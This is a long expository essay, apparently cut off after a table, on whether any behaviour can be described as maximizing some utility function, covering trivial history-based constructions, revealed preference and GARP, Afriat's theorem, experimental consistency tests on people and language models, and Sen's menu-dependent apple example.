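# Does Any Behavior Maximize Some Utility Function? The Triviality Objection to Ascribing Goals

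## The claim and its proof

People often explain behavior by ascribing goals. A chess player gives up a rook in order to win, and a thermostat, loosely speaking, turns on the heating in order to keep a room at 20 degrees. Decision theory, the formal study of choice, makes such explanations exact by saying that a system has a goal if its behavior maximizes some function, called a utility function. The triviality objection is that for any behavior, even a stone's, someone can write down a function which that behavior maximizes, so showing that a system maximizes some utility function does not distinguish a chess player from a stone.

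The mathematical claim behind the objection is correct, and its proof takes a few lines. It holds only if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, a condition that is easy to overlook.

### Outcomes, histories and policies

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a preferred option gets a higher number. When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results to get the expected utility. A ticket with a 30 percent chance of a prize with utility 10, and otherwise utility 0, has an expected utility of 3, so someone who maximizes expected utility would choose it over a guaranteed utility of 2.

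A utility function can assign numbers to outcomes or to histories. An outcome is a state of the world that behavior brings about, described without mentioning the behavior, such as the room being at 20 degrees. A history is the complete step-by-step record of what a system observed and did. For example, the thermometer read 18, the heating went on, the thermometer read 19, and the heating stayed on. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a typical formal version, in which an agent and its environment exchange actions and observations at each time step and a utility function assigns every finite history a number between 0 and 1.

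A policy is a rule that specifies what the system does after every possible history, including histories that never occur. It contains far more than any record of behavior, which covers only the one history that occurred.

### The construction

Take any system whose policy, call it $\pi$, leaves nothing to chance. Define a utility function on histories as follows:

$U_\pi(h) = 1$ if every action in the history $h$ is the one that $\pi$ prescribes at that point, and $U_\pi(h) = 0$ otherwise.

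The system can be in any environment, lawful or random. The environment determines the observations, and at every step the system takes the action that $\pi$ prescribes. So in every history with nonzero probability, all the actions match, and the history is worth 1. The expected utility is therefore 1. Since no history is worth more than 1, no other policy can do better in any environment.

A rival policy's score is the probability that its run never departs from $\pi$. This score is below 1 if there is any chance of a departure, so the rival ties with $\pi$ only if the two differ solely after histories that never occur in the given environment.

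For example, suppose a machine faces a lamp and a button for three steps. At each step the lamp is lit or dark, and the machine presses the button or doesn't. That gives four combinations per step and $4^3 = 64$ possible histories. Suppose the machine presses exactly when the lamp is lit. There are eight possible sequences of lit and dark, and the policy fixes all three actions for each, so 8 of the 64 histories match the policy and get utility 1, while the other 56 get 0. The table compares the expected utility of some policies under this function, first with a lamp that is lit at random half the time and then with a lamp that is always lit.

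| Policy | Random lamp | Lamp always lit |
|---|---|---|
| Press when the lamp is lit | 1 | 1 |
| Always press | 1/8 | 1 |
| Never press | 1/8 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Press when the lamp is dark | 0 | 0 |

When the lamp is always lit, the machine that always presses scores as well as the original, because both do the same thing in that environment.

The same construction works for any policy. If the machine follows its own rule, it can get into 2 situations at the first step, 4 at the second and 8 at the third. That makes 14 yes-or-no decisions and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ different ways of behaving. Each has its own set of eight matching histories, and so its own utility function, which assigns 1 to those histories and 0 to all others. A utility function built from the behavior itself in this way is called trivial. Writing it down requires already knowing the policy,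 so it adds no predictions to those the policy already gives.

The AI researcher Daniel Dewey gave an early version of the argument for artificial agents. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) examines several designs for extremely intelligent agents, including the O-maximizer, which chooses actions to maximize the expected utility of its interaction history. In a draft circulated that spring, Dewey wrote that it would be convenient to show that all O-maximizers share some characteristic pattern of behavior, as he thought reward maximizers do. He could not, because every agent turns out to be an O-maximizer. He proved this as above, by assigning a history utility 1 if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

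One variant, in Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives the system a utility of 1 for each step at which it follows its policy, and sums these. This works if the run never ends early but can fail otherwise. Suppose the policy's action at the first of three steps switches the system off permanently. Following the policy then yields a total of 1, while deviating at the first step and following the policy at the other two yields 2. The all-or-nothing function avoids this problem because a single deviation loses all the utility.

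An observer can also ascribe a utility function without knowing the agent's whole policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any single observed history is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

### What happens if only outcomes count

All of this assumes that the utility function ranges over histories. Suppose instead that it assigns values only to outcomes, such as the final count of button presses. With the random lamp, a machine that presses whenever the lamp is lit ends with a count of 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. A machine that ignores the lamp can guarantee any of these counts by pressing that many times. The first machine's expected utility is a weighted average of the four values, which equals the highest of them only if all four are equal. Copying the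 lamp is therefore optimal only if the function gives every count the same value.

### A constant function, and systems that toss coins

That exception is the second trivial route. If a utility function assigns the same number to every history, or to every outcome, then all actions are equally good, and the system maximizes utility whatever it does.

The result is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer from a system's behavior what reward (a number received at each step) it acts to obtain. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) recall the classical finding that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every system whose outputs count as decisions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* using causal models, which represent a system as variables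 linked by cause and effect. If a constant utility is allowed, every variable in such a model counts as an agent. They observe that modeling something in this way leads to no false predictions, but also to none with any content.

The two routes are trivial for different reasons. A constant function makes every policy optimal, so knowing it doesn't help an observer predict what the system will do. The function with values 1 and 0 picks out the system's behavior exactly, but only because we define it from that behavior.

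For a system that randomizes, the only option left is a utility function that is close to constant. Suppose a machine presses with probability 0.9 and holds back with probability 0.1, whatever the lamp does. Its expected utility is 0.9 times the expected utility of pressing plus 0.1 times that of holding back. If one action had higher expected utility, the machine would do better by always taking it. So the mixture is optimal only if both actions have equal expected utility. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the general result that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities and that there is always a best policy that involves no randomness.

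A utility function over histories can therefore rationalize this machine (present it as maximizing something) only as indifferent. If the same function has to fit in every environment, including those in which the sequence of lights is fixed in advance, it may depend on what the lamp does but not on what the machine does. The function also doesn't explain the 0.9, since a machine with a fair coin, or one that always presses, maximizes it too. Counting the result of each internal toss among the machine's observations avoids this, because the policy is then deterministic and the first construction applies again.

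### A stone

Suppose a stone lies on the ground for three steps. At each step the sun either shines on it or doesn't, and the stone either stays put or moves, which gives 64 possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the eight histories in which the stone always stays put and 0 to the rest. The stone never moves, so it scores 1 whatever the sun does and maximizes this function. An object that rolled away at the second step would score 0. A constant utility function also fits, because every behavior maximizes it.

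It is odd to count movement among the stone's options, since nobody thinks the stone could have moved. Removing that option does not help, though, because if a stone can only stay put, then staying put is the best it can do under every utility function. Abel and colleagues mention a rock that has the goal of rolling down a hill, and another whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock. They also mention a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which one could describe as having that goal.

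Jørgensen and colleagues exclude the stone by reserving the term "non-trivial agent" for systems whose rule of behavior differs between at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms. The stone's rule never differs. But under this definition, any system whose rule does change, for whatever reason, can still have a constant utility function. A hinge that rusts stiff in a wet climate and swings freely in a dry one responds differently to the same push, so with a constant utility function it would count as a non-trivial agent.

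### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

Discussions of the claim often bring in a famous theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is a different result, and it runs in a different direction. They started from someone who ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and they put four conditions on the ranking:

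- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: whoever ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the ranking, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: whoever prefers L to M also prefers a gamble between L and some third lottery N to the same gamble between M and N.

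The theorem is that a person's ranking of lotteries meets these conditions if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is conditional, so it does not show that any actual person or machine meets the four conditions, or that whoever meets them calculates anything. It also does not show what happens to those who violate the conditions, such as whether they lose resources, although people often cite it for such claims. The post *there are no coherence theorems* collects and disputes several of these claims, including the assertion that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources.

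The theorem leaves open what an outcome is. If histories can be outcomes, the four conditions rule out almost no observed behavior. Hibbard explains why in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Each history contains the action that led to it, so two different actions lead to lotteries with no history in common. Independence concerns only pairs of gambles that share a component. A system choosing between actions never faces such a pair, so its choices cannot reveal a violation. As Shah observes, the conditions are even weaker in a world without chance. They then require only transitive preferences over outcomes, which an observer can always ascribe to the system by ranking the history it chose above those it did not.

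The trivial function passes all four tests. Under it, a lottery's value is the probability that the history will match the policy, and ranking lotteries by such a probability means ranking them by expected utility.

### Three conclusions

People draw three different conclusions from the construction, and it supports only one of them without help.

One is that utility theory is empty. Philosophers make a version of this charge about a person who acts against her own ranking of ends. One reply is that the end she pursued must have been the most important to her after all. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* argues that if her ranking is revised to fit whatever end she acts on, the requirement that her ends be coherent becomes vacuous. This is right about a theory that allows every utility function over histories, but not about one that restricts which functions are admissible. In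 the example of the counter, if utility depends only on the final reading, the only utility functions that a machine that copies the lamp maximizes are constant. Economists who study consumers likewise define utility over the goods people buy, so purchases can contradict the theory.

The next conclusion, that fit is no evidence of agency, does follow. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Some utility function over histories is certain to fit a system's behavior whether the system is an agent or a stone, so finding that one fits does not change the odds that the system is an agent. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives a similar reconstruction of Shah's argument, which started a long dispute among AI researchers. In this reconstruction, any behavior maximizes some utility function,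 and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not imply being goal-directed.

The conclusion is only that any behavior fits some utility function or other. Fit with a particular function named beforehand can still be informative. Suppose someone predicts that the machine will act so as to match the lamp, and it does so three times out of three. A coin-tossing machine would manage that in one run out of eight, so the result favors the prediction over the coin by eight to one. It doesn't favor an agent over a photocell wired to the button, which would also score three out of three. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) builds this idea into a formula for extracting preferences from physical systems. A structure gives less support to a utility function if many other structures would satisfy that function equally well. The constant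 function therefore gets very little support, since all 16,384 ways of behaving maximize it. The function with values 1 and 0 avoids this penalty because only one way of behaving maximizes it, so the paper also treats functions that take longer to describe as less probable to begin with.

The last conclusion is that agency is a matter of interpretation. Abel and colleagues defend a view of this sort, arguing that a system's agency is always relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adaptation. From the examples of the rock and the zero reward, they infer that telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires an additional principle. The construction supports this inference, but nothing about trivial functions supports their further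 claim that the choice of principle is arbitrary. They say it is still an open question which principles are defensible, and they offer a philosophical argument, leaving a formal proof to later work.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion also needs another premise, since temperature readings are relative to a scale and physicists do not conclude that heat is subjective. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed formula converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, whereas two rules about which goals are admissible may give opposite verdicts on the same thermostat, with no formula to convert between them. Whether one rule is better than the other depends on the reasons for each, and the trivial function provides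 no reason for either.

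## A shopper's purchases and the charge of tautology

Economists faced the problem of which goals to allow long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to explain purchases by preferences and could observe only the purchases. They usually limit in advance what a utility function may depend on. In consumer theory, it depends only on the goods a person buys. Critics have argued for decades that the theory still fits whatever anyone buys, but economists have a test that a shopper can fail.

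### Preferences read off purchases

Jeremy Bentham and other early utility theorists treated utility as a quantity, pleasure minus pain, that one could in principle measure and add up. Hammond recounts in *Rationality in Economics* how economists gave up this view. In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen showed that demand theory needs only a ranking of bundles, where a bundle is a list of quantities such as one loaf and two liters of milk. Any function that puts the bundles in the same order represents that ranking equally well.

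In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of the consumer that would start from choices and make no use of utility. If a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who buys A when she could have afforded B never buys B when she can afford A. With three or more goods, her choices can satisfy this axiom and still reveal preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such circles by covering chains of choices.

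Hammond thinks this left economists with a much weaker idea of rationality. Bentham's followers expected people to maximize something in particular, but after Samuelson a shopper could have almost any ranking and count as rational, as long as they stuck to it. Even someone who consistently chose the worst thing available would count, so Hammond thinks rationality requires more than consistency.

### Mute, vacuous or unfalsifiable

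In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) described how definitions alone can make people count as maximizing their own utility. An observer who sees someone choose x and reject y says the person has revealed a preference for x, then defines the person's utility as a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers. A single-minded egoist and a "raving altruist" therefore both maximize their own utility, as does anyone whose choices are consistent. Sen called this "a remarkably mute theory" because it explains behavior by preferences and defines preferences by behavior. In the 1720s, Joseph Butler was already preaching against this way of making everyone an egoist.

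Sen did not conclude that the theory is empty, because it requires consistency, and someone who picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x violates it. But he saw a difficulty in testing this on everyday choices. People like variety, so a shopper who buys fish one day and beef the next is not being inconsistent, and the more time passes between two choices, the harder it is to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unfalsified, and some who thought it "patently false".

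The philosopher Adrian Piper turns the charge into a dilemma in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. If utility maximization is to explain everything people do, it is either vacuous, because every piece of behavior confirms it, or, when formulated more carefully, self-contradictory. The more careful version treats maximizing utility both as one more end for a person to weigh against others and as not such an end. Piper argues that the model needs restrictions on which ends count, but does not object to it in the settings economists built it for, such as investments or insurance.

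In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of that book, Piper also rejects two defenses of the theory. One is that people who act against their own interests are satisfying unconscious desires. But there is no firm limit on which unconscious desires an observer may invoke, so the observer can always find one that fits. The other defense, Samuelson's, is to drop mental states and speak only of behavior. Here Piper follows Sen in arguing that a choice can reveal a preference only if there is something inside the person for it to reveal. And if a person prefers to hide her real preferences, her visible choices satisfy that preference, so the theory still fits.

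The economist Geoffrey Hodgson objects to calling utility maximization a tautology, as its critics often do. A tautology is true by definition. In *Utility Maximization Is an Unfalsifiable and Inadequate Explanation of Human Behavior*, Hodgson argues that people might not maximize utility, but no observation could show this, because some utility function fits any behavior, even a car's or a robot's. He therefore takes reports that rats and fish maximize utility as a sign of weakness in the theory. Unlike the tautology "she buys what she buys", the claim that a single ranking of goods guides a shopper's purchases may be wrong.

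Lawrence Boland had used unfalsifiability to defend the theory. In a 1981 paper he argued that critics such as Herbert Simon, who held that people do not maximize, were wasting their time. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik 1999) reconstructs his argument, which starts from the hypothesis that every decision maker maximizes something. Boland concluded that this hypothesis can be neither verified nor falsified. It can't be verified because there is no end of decision makers to check, and it can't be falsified because there is no end of things a person might be maximizing, so ruling out one leaves the rest.

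The second step is logically invalid. Dasgupta and colleagues offer a silly counterexample, the claim that everyone raised outside a clinic breathes in, during the first year of life, some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by the age of 25. The candidate pollutants are endless too, but one such person with a full head of hair at 30 refutes the claim. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, had found a counterexample in utility theory. Suppose a consumer strictly prefers a to b, likes b at least as much as c, and likes c at least as much as a. A utility function V would then need V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a). No number is greater than itself, so this one cycle of choices rules out all the infinitely many candidate functions.

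Parts of the theory cannot be refuted in this way. Mongin notes that no finite number of observations could refute the assumption that preferences are continuous (free of sudden jumps). Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, use utility maximization as their example of a theory that makes some testable claims, such as transitivity, and some untestable ones.

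Boland later answered that he had been asking whether anyone could ever defeat one defense of the hypothesis, and that its logical form had never been his point. Whenever a critic shows that some function violates an axiom, a defender can assert that the person maximizes another function that does not. The blog post *Zombie Rationality* proves that nobody can defeat this defense as long as the defender may choose any function. The proof is a variant of the trivial construction, with an agent whose only desire is to annoy economists by doing what supposedly maximizes nothing.

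So Mongin and Boland were talking about different hypotheses. Evidence can refute the claim that a shopper has a fixed ranking of fixed bundles, but not the claim that she maximizes some function of anything whatever. The economist John Quiggin, whom the post quotes, complains that some of his colleagues draw strong conclusions from the refutable claim and retreat to the trivial one when challenged with evidence.

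### Two purchases that do not fit together

Suppose a shopper buys only bread and milk. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a liter of milk costs 2, and she buys one loaf and two liters. On Tuesday a loaf costs 2 and a liter costs 1, and she buys two loaves and one liter. Both days she spends 5 and buys more of the more expensive good.

| | Cost at Monday's prices | Cost at Tuesday's prices |
|---|---|---|
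| Monday's bundle (1 loaf, 2 liters) | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday's bundle (2 loaves, 1 liter) | 4 | 5 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on another loaf, for a total of three loaves and one liter. She chose Monday's bundle instead, so it must rank at least as high as three loaves and one liter and therefore, if more is better, strictly above Tuesday's bundle. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle plus an extra liter, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's bundle must rank strictly above Monday's. No utility function that increases with each good can satisfy both conditions.

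This result depends on three assumptions, and the conflict disappears if the observer gives up any one of them.

The first assumption is that more is better. Without it, a constant function fits her purchases, as it would fit any others. A function that assigns 1 to the two bundles she bought and 0 to every other bundle also fits them. This is the trivial construction again, and it works for any finite list of purchases, even when the function is defined only over goods. Economists do not treat the assumption as beyond question. Hammond, for example, points out that one can have too much good wine.

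The second assumption is that her tastes are stable. If they can change, her utility could be the number of loaves times the fourth power of the number of liters on Monday, and the fourth power of the number of loaves times the number of liters on Tuesday. On both days more is better, and her purchase is the best she can afford. On Monday, her bundle of one loaf and two liters scores 1 × 2⁴ = 16, while three loaves and one liter score 3. One can combine the two formulas into a single function of bread, milk and the date, as *Zombie Rationality* recommends. That would work equally well for a shopper who chose her purchases at random.

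The third assumption is that the observer has the right list of goods. Suppose that on Tuesday only, she also bought two units of a good the observer did not record, at a price of 1 each. If that good cost 1 on Monday as well, Tuesday's full bundle would have cost 6 on Monday, more than the 5 she spent. Her Monday purchase then doesn't show that she preferred Monday's bundle to Tuesday's, and the conflict is gone. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) reports a general version of this result, which Hal Varian proved in 1988. If all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, the gaps can always be filled with values that make the data consistent. An observer can also redescribe the goods, so that bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday count as different things.

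For this reason Dasgupta and colleagues hold that, outside a perfectly controlled environment, an observer can test the maximization hypothesis only together with a description of the options. They add that this is true of hypotheses in general, since every experiment relies on background assumptions that it does not test. This makes the difficulty less damning. If two observers settle the goods, the period and which direction counts as "better" before the shopper goes out, they can check by arithmetic whether her purchases fit. They cannot reasonably disagree about the result, though they may still disagree about whether those were the right things to settle.

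### Afriat's theorem

Comparing bundles in pairs is enough for two shopping trips. For longer records economists use the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which Varian introduced in 1982. Let $p_t$ be the list of prices on occasion $t$ and $q_t$ the bundle bought then, so that $p_t q_s$ is what the bundle from occasion $s$ would have cost at the prices of occasion $t$. Crawford and De Rock state the axiom in these steps:

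- The shopper directly reveals a preference for $q_t$ over $q_s$ if $p_t q_t \ge p_t q_s$, meaning that she could have afforded $q_s$ when she bought $q_t$.
- She reveals a preference for $q_t$ over $q_s$, perhaps indirectly, if a chain of such direct comparisons leads from one to the other.
- Her purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever she reveals a preference for $q_t$ over $q_s$, then $p_s q_s \le p_s q_t$. In words, when she bought $q_s$, the bundle she likes at least as much was not cheaper.

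The bread-and-milk shopper violates the last condition because each day she spent 5, although the bundle she had revealed to be at least as good cost 4.

Sydney Afriat's theorem, from 1967, connects this check to utility. For any finite record of prices and purchases, the following are equivalent:

1. Some utility function without a point of satiation rationalizes the record.
2. Some utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good rationalizes it. (Concave means, roughly, that the shopper likes mixtures at least as much as extremes.)
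3. The record satisfies GARP.
4. There are numbers $U_t \ge 0$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, one pair for each occasion, such that $U_t - U_s \le \lambda_s (p_s q_t - p_s q_s)$ for every pair of occasions.

In the fourth condition, $U_t$ is the utility of the bundle from occasion $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. For the shopper, the condition requires $U_1 - U_2 \le \lambda_2(4-5) = -\lambda_2$ and $U_2 - U_1 \le \lambda_1(4-5) = -\lambda_1$. Adding these inequalities gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive. If a record passes, a computer can find suitable values of $U_t$ and $\lambda_t$ by linear programming, and these define a utility function. The utility of any bundle $q$ is the smallest value of $U_s + \lambda_s (p_s q - p_s q_s)$ over all occasions $s$.

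Like the trivial functions, this function comes from the behavior it is supposed to explain. But the attempt to construct it can fail, and it has implications beyond the recorded purchases. For example, Monday's purchase alone limits what the shopper can consistently buy on Tuesday, when she has 5 to spend at the new prices. She can afford up to two and a half loaves. Because Monday's bundle now costs only 4, whatever she buys will reveal a preference for it over that bundle. To stay consistent, she must therefore choose something she could not have afforded on Monday, which means buying fewer than one and two-thirds loaves. This rules out a third of her budget line. The trivial function with values 1 and 0 on her bundles rules out nothing until someone has seen what she buys.

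The first two conditions are equivalent, so if any non-satiated utility function fits a shopper's purchases, a concave one fits too. Purchases in ordinary markets, where prices do not depend on how much one buys, therefore cannot show whether her utility is concave. So even when she passes the test, the theorem does not single out her utility function. Crawford and De Rock describe methods for putting bounds on her preferences. These bounds are wide when there are few observations and narrow as more prices and purchases are observed.

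### How easily random purchases pass

The axiom rules out only a third of Tuesday's budget line. A shopper with no preferences, who picked a point on each day's budget line at random, would violate the axiom only if she landed in the forbidden third on both days. That happens one time in nine, so she would pass the test eight times out of nine.

Stephen Bronars made this kind of calculation standard in 1987, borrowing the idea of uniformly random choice from a 1962 paper by Gary Becker. He defined the power of a test as the probability that random purchases on the observed budget lines violate GARP, which is about 11 percent in the example. Power depends on the position of the budget lines. If the shopper had been so much richer on Tuesday that the two lines never crossed, any purchases that used up both budgets would have passed. The budget lines in household data often don't cross, because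 incomes rise while relative prices barely move.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, observe that when data pass a revealed preference test, it is hard to know whether to celebrate economic theory or to suspect that "almost anything goes". They use a measure proposed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, which is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of possible behavior that would pass. A score near 1 requires a theory that fits nearly everyone's behavior and excludes nearly everything else. The unrestricted claim that people maximize some function of their histories would score exactly 0, since all possible behavior would pass, including that of the stone and the random shopper.

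Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a panel of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change economists' assessment of how well their theories perform. Demuynck (2015), in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, added confidence intervals, also using Spanish data. His sample is 671 tobacco-buying households, each observed for eight quarters, with purchases in 14 categories. Besides GARP, he tested three models of people who plan over time. In the life-cycle model, households spread their spending over the years according to one unchanging utility function. In one habit model, last quarter's tobacco affects this quarter's utility. In the other, past tobacco builds up a stock of addiction that gradually wears off. The approximate rates in the table are derived from the difference and ratio of the two pass rates, which Demuynck publishes.

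| Model | Real households that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Life cycle | 0.15% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Habit, last quarter only | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| Habit as a stock of addiction | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

More than nine households in ten are consistent with maximizing a utility function, but this is weak support for the model because random purchases would pass the same test about as often. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference, from −0.008 to 0.033, includes zero. The life-cycle model, by contrast, rules out nearly all behavior, and its implied pass rate amounts to a single household. Of the four models, only the addiction model has an interval clearly above zero. Like a trivial utility function over histories, it lets utility depend on the past, but only through tobacco and in a prescribed way, so it still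 excludes most random behavior.

### Budget experiments on people

Experimenters can avoid the weakness of household data by setting the prices themselves so that the budget lines cross often. In a common design, the subject divides an amount between two accounts with different payout rates, and a random draw with equal odds decides which account is paid out. The rates change from round to round. Sen's worries about variety and the passage of time lose much of their force here, because both goods are money and tastes have at most an hour to change. Few people would rather have less money.

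With enough rounds, though, almost everyone violates GARP at some point. The share of people who satisfy it exactly has ranged from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent across experiments, depending on the design and the subjects. Researchers therefore usually report how far a subject falls short. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, is the fraction to which one has to shrink the budgets before the violations disappear. For the bread-and-milk shopper it is 0.8, because once each day's budget is scaled down from 5 to 4, neither purchase reveals a strict preference. One can say that she wasted a fifth of her money, since each day she paid 5 when a bundle she had revealed to be at least as good cost 4. But the more error a researcher allows, the more often random choices pass the test.

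Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2011), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, applied this method outside the university laboratory in a large field experiment and combined the results with data on the subjects' social and economic circumstances. The published version of 2014 covers 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel, each of whom made 25 choices. The average index was about 0.88, so the typical subject's budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent to remove the inconsistencies. Richer and better educated people were more consistent, as were men and the young. After adjustment for income and education, people whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. Consistency therefore seems to measure something about people that matters outside the experiment, which one would not expect if all behavior were equally consistent.

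In an earlier draft, Choi and colleagues go further. They stress that they allow any consistent preference ordering, and reason that if no utility function fits a person's choices, the choices cannot be purposeful. This does not follow, because the bread-and-milk shopper may have had guests on Tuesday who eat a lot of toast, in which case both purchases had a purpose. Dasgupta and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, from game theory. A player chooses strategies but cares about outcomes, which also depend on the opponent. In one of their games, the player does best to pick strategy a from the options a, b and c. When d replaces c, the opponent's play shifts and the player does best to pick b, although a is still available and d goes unused. The player's choices of strategy violate the weak axiom, even though the payoffs show that the player had the same goal both times.

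A high score doesn't show that a subject is an agent either. A one-line program that puts half of every budget into each account satisfies GARP at all prices, because someone maximizing the product of the two amounts would do the same. Its index is a perfect 1, higher than most of the Dutch subjects would score. Random choosers are the standard benchmark for these tests, but they are easy to outscore, and adding rounds or goods makes the test harder for them but not for a fixed rule like this one. The test excludes constant functions and functions of the date but not simple mechanisms like this program, so a researcher needs a reason beyond a high score to call a subject an agent.

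### Language models as shoppers

In 2023 Yiting Chen and co-authors gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI language model then behind ChatGPT. The choices concerned risk, payments over time, sharing with another person, and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated two of these tasks on four models. In its risk task, the model divides 100 points between two accounts, one of which pays out. In its sharing task, the model divides them between itself and another agent, with a different exchange rate for each. Each simulation has 25 rounds with varying budget lines.

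According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the average index in Chen's experiment exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for human subjects in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 wasted, in Afriat's sense, less than a third of a percent of its budgets. The tests had enough power for Chen's purposes, but they used only two goods and few budgets. With two goods, any cycle of preferences contains a direct conflict between two choices, so the test cannot detect a subject whose choices conflict only over longer chains. *Revealed Rationality* suggests richer tests, which are easy to run on language models because a model can answer far more questions than a person will.

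Later work makes the early score look less like a fixed trait of language models. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning a model a role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, and a 2024 study by Seror in which models differed from one another when the choices concerned moral questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that results across this literature vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

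*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) helps show where the variation comes from. Before a language model picks an answer, it computes a score for each possible next word, and the paper treats the scores of the option labels as a utility index. Where the scores are not public, as with ChatGPT, it estimates the utilities from the model's choices. It then runs six checks, including transitivity, monotonicity (more is better) and whether adding an irrelevant option changes the comparison between two others. The results separate two properties that a single consistency score would combine. The models are coherent about the economic content of the options, much like the rational agents of a textbook, but they do not ignore features with no economic meaning. The letter that labels an option would be one such feature.

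A human shopper could in principle have the same weakness, and a critic could fit a utility function to her choices in the usual way, by saying that she cares about labels. That would explain nothing, so labels are kept off the list of goods. It is less clear what belongs on the list for a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the classical theory presumes a single agent who chooses from explicit budget sets, whereas in these experiments the prompt stands in for the budget and the generated text for the bundle. A tester who combines answers to differently worded prompts assumes that the wording is not part of what the model chooses between, and that one shopper with fixed tastes gave all the answers. If a model makes one set of choices when told to act as an economist and a conflicting set when told to act as a biotechnologist, a tester applying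 GARP will find one inconsistent shopper or two consistent ones, depending on whether the two sets were pooled or tested separately.

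## The guest who leaves the last apple: how finely to describe options

Whether a shopper contradicts herself depends on what counts as buying the same thing twice, and economists usually settle this with a list of goods. Such a list is not enough to describe the options of a dinner guest in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it but takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

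The guest's options are taking nothing (x), taking the first apple (y) and taking the second apple (z). When she can have x or y, she picks x. When she can have x, y or z, she picks y. This breaks contraction consistency, under which someone who picks an option from a larger set also picks it from any smaller set that still contains it. It also breaks Samuelson's weak axiom, because she picks y when she could have had x, and x when she could have had y. No utility function over x, y and z fits her choices, since the first requires U(x) > U(y) and the second requires U(y) > U(x). Choices like hers are menu-dependent, meaning that the ranking of two options changes with what else is available.

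The guest's choices become consistent if taking the last apple and taking an apple while others remain count as different options. She then ranks taking an apple while others remain above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0, respectively, fit both of her choices.

How much this repair gives away depends on how far the redescription goes. Suppose the guest meets baskets with one, two, three, four and five apples, all alike, and each time either takes one or doesn't. That makes 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns. If she is never indifferent between two options, a fixed ranking allows the following numbers of them:

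| What counts as a separate option | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; an apple | 2 |
| Nothing; the last apple; an apple with others left | 4 |
| Nothing; an apple from a basket of one; from a basket of two; and so on | 32 |

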